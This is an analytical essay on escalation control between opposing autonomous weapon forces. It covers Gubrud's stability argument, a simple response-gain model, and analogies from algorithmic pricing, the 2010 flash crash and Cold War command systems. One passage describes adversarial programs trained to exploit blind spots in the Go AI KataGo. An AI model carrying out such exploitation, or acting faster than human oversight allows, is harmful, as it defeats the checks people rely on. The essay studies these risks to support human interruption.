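# Engineering stability between opposing military robot forces: escalation control, preemption and human interruption

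## The argument and the terms it rests on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If two rival states relied on such weapons and stationed them within reach of each other, each side's software would react to the other side's movements and shots, often within seconds. Escalation control, the effort to keep a clash within chosen limits of force, area and targets, would then depend largely on how the two sets of machines interact and on whether anyone could step in when that interaction goes wrong. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Cold War strategists, who worked on a similar one when the opposing forces were nuclear and people made most of the decisions.

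The physicist Mark Gubrud (2014) argued in *Stopping killer robots*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a confrontation between two robot forces would be extremely hard to make stable, even if the designers on both sides wanted restraint.

Gubrud took his doctorate in low-temperature and nanoscale experimental physics and came to weapons policy through arms control for new technologies. In 2013 he was at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Gubrud, 2013), a talk on a possible autonomous weapons convention, had already traced a fast robot arms race to the American use of drones since 2001. He wrote the 2014 article to win support for a ban too, so its argument about stability comes from an advocate. But he thought the weapons could be militarily potent, and concluded from this that they were a great threat and that the major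 powers would not seriously consider prohibiting them without substantial pressure from civil society.

### The five premises

Gubrud's reasoning comes apart into five claims.

1. Making a confrontation between robot forces stable would be hard for a single cooperating team that designed both sides. For two hostile teams it would be harder.
2. Each force is a system-of-systems, made of separately built sensors, weapons, networks and command software that work together. Such systems break down in unexpected ways when they interact.
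3. Designers may make limited escalation a goal, but they must also avoid defeat by preemption, which means an attack by an enemy who believes that he is about to be attacked himself. This second need is imperative, and it keeps both forces at the edge of instability.
4. In the Cold War, human judgment interrupted military responses that warnings, plans or procedures called for.
5. Machines that act faster than people can think remove the chance of such an interruption.

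A machine that breaks down unexpectedly can still fail harmlessly. A drone that loses its bearings, for example, can land. The claim about preemption is meant to explain why these machines would not fail harmlessly. A side that fears losing most of its force in the first minute cannot risk software that waits when the sensors disagree, so its engineers have a reason to make it fire in doubtful cases. The claims about the Cold War and about speed are meant to explain why no person would be there to catch the mistake.

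Critics can therefore reject one of the argument's claims and accept the others. A critic who rejects only the claim about preemption can agree that complex forces misbehave and still hold that engineers could build slow, forgiving ones. Rejecting only the claim about speed would let a critic rely on people to stop the exchange. On human control, Robohub's *Stopping killer robots* (2014) reprints a passage in which Gubrud quoted the legal scholars Anderson and Waxman, who expected the human role to shift gradually from full command to partial command and then to oversight. Gubrud asked how people could remain in control at that last stage if the machines acted with superhuman speed.

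### How the case grew after 2014

Two years later Gubrud described the danger of war at more length in *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He dated his concern to 1988, when a US Navy air defence system mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. He accepted that human error was probably the deciding factor, but he was struck by the combination of heavy reliance on complex automation, little time, and uncertain warnings of imminent danger. He called this the classic pattern of accidental war.

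The essay adds that hostile design teams are worse than a single one because neither can examine the other's code, so their programs may first interact fully in a real crisis. Gubrud wrote that complex software already fails unpredictably, and he singled out "competitive autonomous agents designed in secrecy by hostile teams". He also separated two dangers that the 2014 premises treat as one: networks of autonomous weapons could start a war by accident, and they could rapidly enlarge a war that began for another reason. He thought control could pass to machines without a government choosing to give it up, because commanders would hand over decisions as a military necessity. He cited Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, who had said that the United States might need to delegate authority to machines because people cannot operate as fast.

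Gubrud conceded that states might never let machines launch nuclear weapons, and that a war between the United States and China or Russia might stay conventional. He argued that nobody should want to find out. His essay is therefore an argument about acceptable risk, but he did not estimate how large the risk is.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer make the fullest scholarly case that autonomous weapons will spread easily and feed an arms race, making crises less stable and escalation more likely. Their argument starts from a tactical advantage. A weapon that needs no radio link leaves the enemy no link to jam, and it reacts faster than a remotely controlled weapon because it doesn't wait for an operator's command. Once both sides have given up the link, software written in advance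 determines how their weapons react to each other.

Altmann and Sauer then imagine a severe political crisis in which opposing swarms (large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves) are deployed close together. At a sign of attack, the control software has a split second to evade or strike back, and striking back is attractive because a swarm that waits may not survive. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could trigger a strike. The two sides cannot rehearse the encounter together, and no analyst can work out every course it might take. As evidence that interactions between algorithms do get out of control, they cite civilian cases such as the stock market crash of May 2010.

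Altmann and Sauer distinguish unwanted escalation from the temptation to attack on purpose. Autonomous weapons spare soldiers' lives, may cost little, and in swarms are hard to defend against. Altmann and Sauer admit that none of these facts is new or enough by itself to make an attack likely, but the combination worries them. They also extend the argument to nuclear forces. Swarms might threaten missile launchers or command posts, and even if no attacker had much confidence in such a strike, the possibility would add to distrust between nuclear powers. The mechanism operates only when both sides have autonomous weapons, a limit that matters when reading Gubrud.

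The 2017 article develops Gubrud's case and is hardly an independent check on it. Altmann and Gubrud had called for a prohibition together as early as 2004, and Altmann co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Sauer also belongs. The reasoning also has a gap. If nobody can foresee every outcome of an encounter between swarms, escalation is possible, but that does not make it likely, and neither the essay nor the article shows how often it would happen.

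### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapon systems, and that the US definition depends on the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon needs no further action from an operator once it is active. The 2023 version, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a similar description from the user's side, in which the person who launches the weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

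Soldiers and diplomats often speak of a loop instead. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can intervene. These are working labels, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that they are not agreed legal classes. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon with a human on the loop is already autonomous. That is the sensible place to draw the line for Gubrud's argument, because "on the loop" doesn't specify whether the supervisor has two seconds or ten minutes to stop the attack.

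Older defensive guns and missiles make autonomous weapons harder to define, because they can shoot down incoming rockets without waiting for an order. Altmann and Sauer call these systems automatic, since they stand in a fixed place or ride on a ship or trailer and repeat pre-programmed actions against objects in a fairly predictable setting. Autonomous weapons would move through open and changing surroundings and attack many kinds of target, including people. The distinction is least clear where escalation begins, because some "automatic" systems already return fire at the source of an incoming shot, which turns a defensive weapon into an offensive one.

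Gubrud is concerned with how whole systems behave, since a radar, a drone and a command program may each work as intended but together produce an attack that no one planned. American policy debate has begun to move in the same direction. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The paper followed a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

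### Escalation and stability across a strait

An example helps explain the remaining terms. Two hostile states face each other across a narrow strait. Each has 200 one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode, and radar that can detect the other side's drones taking off.

Escalation across the strait could be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate if a government orders a larger attack because it wants a larger fight. It is inadvertent if a government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalation. For example, one side might move fifty drones forward as a precaution, and the other might read the move as the start of an attack. Escalation is accidental if it results from an act nobody intended, such as a launch caused by a faulty sensor.

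These classes are hard to apply to software because they depend on what someone intended. Suppose a program mistakes sunlight on the water for a launch and fires exactly as its rules require. Its engineers intended the rule but not the shot. Accidental escalation is the better name for this, as long as "accidental" isn't taken to mean that the machine was broken.

Stability also has several meanings. Arms-race stability concerns the years before a crisis. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Altmann and Sauer quote, held that a deployment might count as destabilising if it was likely to lead the other side to match it and the first side then to deploy even more. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first in the days when war seems close. Dynamic stability means that interacting systems tend to settle within seconds or minutes of a disturbance rather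 than amplify it. Altmann and Sauer discuss the last two together as crisis instability and escalation, but the strait example shows why it is useful to separate them.

Suppose each state scatters its drones among hidden shelters, so that an attacker would use up two drones for every one it destroyed. Neither side gains by going first, so the confrontation has crisis stability. Suppose also that each side's software launches two drones for every one it sees take off. The force a side returns for each unit it perceives is its response gain, which here is 2. If a malfunction then launches a single drone, the other side sends two, and the replies that follow contain 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If each reply takes five seconds, the group of 64 takes off half a minute after the stray launch. Neither government wanted a fight or stood to gain from one, but the exchange escalated despite crisis stability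 because the confrontation lacked dynamic stability.

In the reverse case, each state parks its 200 drones in rows on open airfields, where a surprise attack by 50 could destroy nearly all of them. Each side's software launches one drone for every two it detects and does not respond to a single drone. If a malfunction sends up eight drones, the other side launches four, the first side responds with two, the other with one, and the exchange ends. The confrontation has dynamic stability because disturbances die out. But any commander who expects war has a strong reason to strike first, since whoever does so wins. The software strengthens that reason, because it would answer an attack by 50 drones with only 25.

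A commander who saw this might raise the response gain as a precaution and bring back the problem in the first case. This is the dilemma in Gubrud's claim about preemption, but the example does not prove that it is inescapable. Hidden shelters and mild software together would give both kinds of stability at once. Gubrud's conclusion also depends on the claim that two rivals, each unsure of the other's plans and programs, would not settle on that arrangement or could not keep to it.

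### What is in use in 2026

Most of the evidence on existing weapons comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. The most common autonomous function in that war is guidance in the last seconds of flight. An operator picks the target, and software keeps the drone on it even after jamming has cut the radio link. Both armies now use this guidance routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, citing a CSIS study, reports that it raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Because a person still selects the target, these drones fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

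A smaller number fall inside it. Russia reportedly fielded a drone called the V2U in early 2025 that can choose targets after launch. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that examples recovered in late 2025 no longer carried the external communications equipment an operator would need. On July 6, 2026, Russian operators sent about half a dozen drones without radio links towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Software on one of them chose a target, probably propane tanks, but the drone struck an apartment building and three people died.

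Ukraine has used such weapons too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* describes a group of about ten that flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut that year, then switched to a mode in which the software searched for targets and struck them. These accounts supersede the CSIS judgment, reported by The Decoder in April 2026, that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield.

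All this remains a small part of the fighting. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that campaigners at the November 2026 arms talks in Geneva, which ended without a commitment to binding rules, described independent strikes in select instances but no widespread rollout. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the military analyst Rob Lee said that automatic target recognition still produced a significant number of errors.

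Machines already fight machines in large numbers. Russia launched more than 41,500 Shahed-type attack drones in the first seven months of 2026, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, and Ukraine sends interceptor drones against them. People fly most of the interceptors. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* reported in June that one large manufacturer had counted dozens of AI-assisted hits among thousands of interceptions. In a newer system, the operator chooses the enemy drone on a screen and orders the attack, and the interceptor then carries out the attack itself, according to Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești*. Even if no person took part, this would be a poor model of Gubrud's confrontation, because a Shahed is essentially a flying bomb headed for a target on the ground. It does not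 usually fire back at the interceptor, so there is usually no exchange of fire that could escalate.

As far as public reporting shows, two largely autonomous forces have not yet faced each other. But armed forces are organising for wider use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described American plans for a command devoted to them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command two months earlier. Until two such forces meet, tests of Gubrud's premises have to rely on evidence from other kinds of interacting machines, from models and war games, and from how people behaved in Cold War crises.

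## Why two hostile systems are hard to make stable together

The exchange across the strait grew because each side launched two drones for every one it saw. Real opponents would seldom have the same response gain, and neither would know the other's. Giving each side a different gain turns the example into a simple model of Gubrud's first premise, that two hostile design teams have a harder job than one team designing both sides.

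### A model with two response gains

State A returns *a* units of force for each unit it perceives, and state B returns *b*. If a malfunction on A's side launches one unit, B answers with *b* units and A answers those with *ab* units. Each full exchange, one reply from each side, therefore multiplies the disturbance by *g* = *ab*.

If *g* is below 1, each exchange is smaller than the last and the fighting dies out. In total, A launches 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) times the first shock, and B launches *b* times as much as A. If *g* is above 1, the fighting grows until one side runs out of weapons or someone stops it. The table assumes, as before, that each reply takes five seconds.

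| *g* | A's total launches, as a multiple of the first shock | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | halves every 10 seconds |
| 0.9 | 10 | halves in about 66 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 | halves in about 11½ minutes |
| 1.1 | no limit | doubles in about 73 seconds (seven exchanges) |
| 4 | no limit | doubles every 5 seconds |

The last row is the strait example, where *a* and *b* were both 2.

Values of *g* just below 1 are dangerous too. If a state with 200 drones launches two of them by mistake and *g* is 0.99, it will go on to launch practically its whole force, even though the confrontation is mathematically stable. Raising *g* by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the total number of drones launched by ten, so engineers working close to the boundary would have to know *g* very precisely.

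Neither side can guarantee stability alone, because each controls only one of the two gains that multiply to give *g*. Suppose A sets its own gain at 0.8, which it considers cautious. If B's gain is 1.2, then *g* is 0.96 and A's total losses from a stray launch are 25 times its original size. If B's gain is 1.3, *g* is 1.04 and the exchange never dies out. A's engineers can't tell which case they are in by measuring their own gain, however carefully they do it. A single team in charge of both sides would avoid the problem by setting both gains at 0.5.

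If both sides perceive incoming force accurately, each can keep its own gain below 1 without knowing the other's, and the product *g* will also be below 1. Errors in perception can undo this. Suppose each side returns 0.9 units for every unit it perceives, but overestimates the incoming force by 20 percent, perhaps because its radar counts some decoys as drones. Each side's actual gain is then 1.08, and *g* is about 1.17. Both governments could say in good faith that they return less than they receive, but the exchange would still double about every 45 seconds.

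If delay only makes every reply come later, *g* stays the same and the exchange runs more slowly, which helps anyone trying to stop it. Delay does harm when it makes a side act on old information. Suppose A's software orders a new response every five seconds but takes ten seconds to register which incoming drones it has already answered. It will answer each drone twice, so a gain that the engineers set at 0.6 will in effect be 1.2. Old information can also prolong a fight after one side has ceased fire, because the other is still replying to what it saw a moment earlier.

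The ancestor of this model is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War and later tried to describe arms races mathematically. If *x* and *y* are the two rivals' levels of armament, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *mx* + *p*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *ny* + *q*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *m* and *n* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms *p* and *q* represent old grievances or goodwill. The race settles if *kl* is smaller than *mn* and runs away if it is larger, so the ratio *kl*/*mn* plays the same role as *g*. Richardson fitted the equations to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913. The fit was close, but a few years of data from one arms race are weak evidence for the equations.

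Richardson admitted that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This is a serious weakness in a theory of governments, because ministers sometimes do stop to think, but it matters less for weapons that follow rules written months earlier.

The model still simplifies a great deal. It treats force as one quantity, whereas software might respond to a drone by jamming it, moving away or doing nothing. Gains can also change with scale. A side might respond to one stray drone with two and to a hundred drones with fifty, in which case a small disturbance would grow for a while and then level off. Nobody has published the response gain of a real weapon. The model does establish that stability depends on both systems together, so neither side can check it by examining only its own system.

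### Two booksellers

In 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, unintentionally produced a runaway loop of this kind. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) recounts that a postdoctoral researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Both sellers offered new copies and let software set their prices.

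According to The Register (2011), profnath's software set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's software set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Together the two steps multiplied prices by about 1.268, so prices rose by 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. They peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

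Each rule made commercial sense by itself. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* repeats Eisen's guess that profnath wanted to have slightly the lowest price, while bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order. Profnath's owner could have read his own pricing rule without finding the problem, because his multiplier was below 1 and the only visible fault was the lack of an upper limit.

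The episode ended when someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* quotes Eisen's observation that bordeebook's price then moved automatically to $134.97. As long as both rules stayed in force, the loop could continue, and it would have taken about seven weeks to bring those prices back to their peak.

The sellers were not enemies, so the case supports only part of the premise. It shows that two designers who do not consult each other can build an unstable pair of systems even when neither wishes the other harm. Eisen could work out both sellers' pricing rules from a few days of public prices because the loop was already running. A military analyst would lack that advantage, because a loop between two armed forces would not run until a crisis began.

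### Why nobody can test the pair beforehand

Engineers who combine several programs usually specify what each must do, run them together, and fix what goes wrong. Two hostile teams can do this only for their own systems, and each has good reason to hide how its system behaves. For example, an enemy who knows that a weapon ignores groups of fewer than five drones will send drones in groups of four.

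Armed forces already keep some radar settings and operating procedures, called war reserve modes, out of use in peacetime so that an enemy cannot record them and prepare a counter. An analyst who watches the other side's drones for years might therefore learn mainly how they behave when their owner knows someone is watching.

Deception is a further difficulty with no counterpart in ordinary engineering. Bridge designers worry about rare combinations of wind and load, but those arise by chance. An enemy will use decoys and false signals to search for inputs that the other side's software handles badly, and he may trigger a response he did not want while probing for something else.

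Any test would also go out of date quickly. If each side changes its software every two weeks during a conflict, the pair changes about once a week.

Each side is also made up of several teams. Suppose each force has five programs, each from a different contractor, covering radar, drones, interceptors, communications and command. The ten programs form 45 pairs. Each side can test the ten pairs within its own force, but nobody can test the other 25, which combine one program from each side. Some faults occur only when three or more programs interact, so counting pairs understates the difficulty.

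The software engineer David Parnas presented much of this argument in 1985. He resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, because he thought nobody could write software for the shield that anyone had reason to trust. In his essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that the programmers could not know the characteristics of the targets and decoys in advance, and that nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Large programs normally become reliable only as people find and correct mistakes in use, and that war would be over too quickly for anyone to do so.

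The rest of the panel, the Eastport Study Group, answered later that year that the software was feasible if the shield consisted of loosely coordinated parts, each able to fight by itself. This is a good answer for one side's system, but it needs an architect with authority over the whole, and nobody has that authority over two opposing forces.

Parnas's conclusion applies to drones at a border only with some adjustment. A missile shield had to stop nearly every warhead on the first attempt, but a drone force can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Parnas worried about a program that fails at its task, whereas Gubrud also worries about programs that each work as intended.

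The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Several faults combined there, none of which would have been serious alone. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. They then reduced the emergency water supply, believing that the reactor had too much.

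Perrow held that systems are prone to what he called "normal accidents" when they have two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little time to recover. He called the accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they seldom happen. Two robot forces facing each other at close range would have both properties to a high degree. However, Perrow rated industries on these properties largely by judgment, and his theory gives little indication of whether an inevitable accident will come in a month or in a century.

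In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that American and Soviet warning networks had become coupled into one system. When one side raised its readiness, the other side's satellites and listening posts detected the change, and its commanders raised readiness too. The first side then detected that response. Each step could be a sensible precaution. Bracken compared the danger with the mobilisations of 1914, when each army's timetable pushed its neighbours to start mobilising.

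History only partly supports Bracken. The superpowers never brought their nuclear forces to full alert in the same crisis, so nobody saw the loop run at high readiness. American alerts in 1962 and 1973 did not set off a matching series of Soviet ones, which suggests that at least one of the model's two gains was low. Each round of the loop also took hours and went through many people.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

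The stock market offers a faster and much better documented example. On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling for most of the day. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), blamed the nervous mood on worsening economic news from Europe and said that by mid-afternoon sellers had difficulty finding buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, traded only on the electronic market of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The company used a program with a target of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

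That rule contains a response gain. For every hundred contracts that changed hands, the program sold nine more, whatever the reason for the trades. This response is weak on its own. A feedback loop running through it would grow only if each contract the program sold led to more than eleven further trades. The official investigation, CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, reported trading of roughly this kind among high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. It described them as passing contracts around like a hot potato. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

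By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index had fallen about 1,000 points.

An automatic safeguard at the CME then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the exchange's computer would stop matching buyers with sellers if a chain of waiting orders threatened to push the price outside a range of six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction like the one that opened each trading day then set a new starting price. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to climb. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

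Share prices recovered less smoothly, because the pause applied only to the futures contract. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. CME Group testified that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the share market kept falling. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the Accenture trades fits its account.

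### What caused the crash

Gubrud relied on the data company Nanex, which blamed the flash crash on delayed price reports from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Freedom to Tinker's *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the stock-market "flash crash?"* summarises the theory. Nanex found hundreds of occasions that day when one exchange sent over 1,000 price quotes for a single share within a second. It could see no economic reason for them and suspected that trading firms were sending quotes to slow down competitors' computers, which it called quote stuffing.

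As the market fell, NYSE prices lagged and so looked higher than prices elsewhere. According to Benefits Canada, sell orders rushed to the NYSE while buy orders went to the other exchanges, and several high-frequency firms stopped trading when they noticed the delays, which left even fewer buyers.

In *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*, Flood obtained the exchange's first admission of the delays, which Nanex put at up to 24 seconds and later at more than 30. In a 2012 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the NYSE had broken market data rules over an extended period that began in June 2008. The SEC explained that late quotes can make buyers appear to be offering more than sellers are asking, and that this causes uncertainty.

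But the delays and the quote stuffing also happened on other days. *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017), which covers 2008 to 2016, reports an average of 917 episodes of quote stuffing a day in 2011, the worst year. It found that quote stuffing widened the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more volatile, so Nanex was right that the practice does harm. But quote stuffing alone cannot explain a crash that happened once, because it occurred hundreds of times a day.

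The official report emphasized the large sale in a market that was already short of buyers. The CME Group (2010) accepted that the pause had helped but objected to the rest, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The figure is correct but rather misleading, because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues looked instead at how much the intermediaries were willing to hold. Over four days, their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of what the fund wanted to sell.

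They also found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. This is the most useful finding for Gubrud's claim about unexpected breakdowns. Nothing in these firms' software had to malfunction. The programs went on doing in the crash what they had done on the three days before it. (All four economists had worked for the CFTC, and the official report drew on an early version of their analysis, so the two are not independent of each other.)

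In a draft study, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order in the E-mini to the millisecond. They supported the official explanation but doubted the US government's later accusation that the London trader Navinder Sarao had contributed to the crash through large sell orders that he meant to cancel. His orders were so far from the market price that they probably had very little effect. They also found a data fault in which reports of some trades were increasingly delayed from the start of the crash. Prices began to recover just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to label those trades as late. They leave open whether the delay helped to cause the crash or was only a symptom.

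The economist Albert Menkveld offers a separate explanation. Some traders normally buy in whichever market is cheapest and immediately sell where the price is higher, which connects a large seller in one market to buyers in all of them. Menkveld (2017) argued that this link weakened on 6 May, so the fund was selling only to local buyers. He and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive in their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*. They did use the fund's own records to refute one of Nanex's claims, that the fund never sent orders for immediate sale. About half of its orders were for immediate sale.

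The evidence favours the official account of the crash, in which programs with different owners and ordinary commercial aims together caused the collapse. The crash therefore supports the claim about unexpected interaction but provides little evidence about hostility. It would be a closer parallel to war if Nanex's theory were correct, because it would then have begun with firms sabotaging their rivals.

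Investigators had a nearly complete record of the trading, but years later they still disagreed about what started the fall and what ended it. According to Aldrich and colleagues, this was because nobody can repeat the event and the trading firms' algorithms are not public. After a clash between two robot forces, the evidence would be poorer, and each government would want to know within minutes whether the other had fired on purpose.

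### Reasons for less pessimism

A loop between machines does not have to end in ruin. The E-mini regained nearly all its losses in under half an hour, and anyone who cites the crash as a warning should explain why. Part of the reason is that the further a price falls below what bargain hunters think a share is worth, the more they buy, which counteracts the fall. The five-second pause may have given them time to act, although Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the pause or the relabelled trade reports contributed more to the recovery.

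This force is weaker in a border clash. Losses might frighten both governments into stopping, but they might equally convince each that it is under attack. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades, but neither side can undo the damage from an explosion. Above all, the CME ran the market and could halt everyone in it at once, whereas two enemies would have to agree on a circuit breaker beforehand or install separate ones.

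Complicated organisations also have a better safety record than one might expect from Perrow's theory. In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that crews ran dangerous, fast and complex operations day after day with few serious accidents. The crews trained constantly, had several people watching the same hazard, and let junior sailors stop a landing if they saw something wrong.

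The political scientist Scott Sagan compared this school with Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found far more close calls than he had expected but no accidental nuclear war, which partly supports both schools.

The carrier crews relied most on practice, learning from thousands of landings with their own aircraft and with colleagues who wanted them to succeed. Good organisation on both sides of the strait would make each force safer to operate and reduce malfunctions, so there would be fewer first shocks. But it would barely change *g*, because the two crews would never have trained together.

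Simulation is the most practical reply, since it tries to supply the missing practice. *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) reproduced the critical parts of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 in nine computer simulations. A defence ministry could go further and run its software against thousands of invented opponents that vary in how quickly they fire and how honestly they signal, looking for combinations that escalate out of control.

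Tests against invented opponents would be worth having. If 1,000 independent trials produce no runaway exchange, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a border with 1,000 encounters a year, that could still mean about three runaway exchanges annually. If 100,000 trials produced none, the limit would fall to about one every 33 years. These limits apply only if the invented opponents resemble the real one, and running more trials does not improve the resemblance.

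Lewis Hammond and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers who test AI systems one at a time will overlook failures that arise only between them. Experiments with the board game Go produced such a failure. The program KataGo learned Go by playing millions of games against versions of itself, and it plays better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could easily defeat the second program, but it had found a type of position that KataGo misjudges and that had hardly ever come up in KataGo's games against itself.

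Tom Tseng and colleagues reported in 2025 on three attempts to repair the weakness, including one that repeatedly retrained the Go program against such attackers. The repairs blocked some known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

The attacks on KataGo show that a deliberate search can find failures even in a program that has beaten every ordinary opponent. A ministry that similarly attacked its own software would probably discover weaknesses before an enemy did. However, the researchers could play against KataGo as often as they liked, under fixed rules. A ministry can test its own software this way, but it can only guess how the enemy's system will behave.

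## Designing machines for limited escalation

Gubrud accepted that designers might want to limit escalation. To do so, they would have to write limits on force, area and targets into software, in terms a machine can check, and decide how firm each limit is. For example, a program might score each possible action by subtracting one point for each drone likely to be lost and ten points for each limit broken. It would break a limit to save fifty drones, but not to save five. A fixed limit would hold regardless of the losses. Gubrud's claim about preemption amounts to a prediction that engineers will choose scores over fixed limits, because keeping to a fixed limit could mean losing the whole force.

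### Limits that both sides can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how enemies can observe limits they have never discussed. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without communicating. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Two governments that want to stop short of all-out war have a similar problem, because each needs a stopping place the other will also expect.

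Schelling thought that the places where escalation can stop are simple and differ in kind from what lies beyond them. In the Second World War, "no gas" was a limit that both sides could recognise, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, American bombers stayed south of the Chinese border, which followed a river that both sides could find on a map.

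In the 1970s, the political scientist Richard Smoke argued that an act is escalatory, whatever its size, if it crosses a limit that is discrete, objective and understood by both sides. This summary of his view comes from an essay on autonomous systems on The Forge, an Australian defence website. The RAND Corporation's definition, which Johnson (2021) quotes in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, is broader because it requires only that one participant considers the threshold significant. Under RAND's definition, engineers cannot tell from their own rules alone whether a machine that follows them will escalate a conflict.

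Many limits that are easy to program are hard for an enemy to recognise. A computer can follow the rule "Launch no more than ten drones an hour", but an observer who sees ten drones take off cannot tell whether ten is the limit or the number that were ready to fly. "Stay on our side of the strait" is easier to recognise because the other side can watch the drones obey it every day. Recognising a limit also takes time. The armies in Korea had months to notice what the enemy was not doing, but in an exchange that reaches 64 drones in half a minute, neither side can learn the other's limits during the fight.

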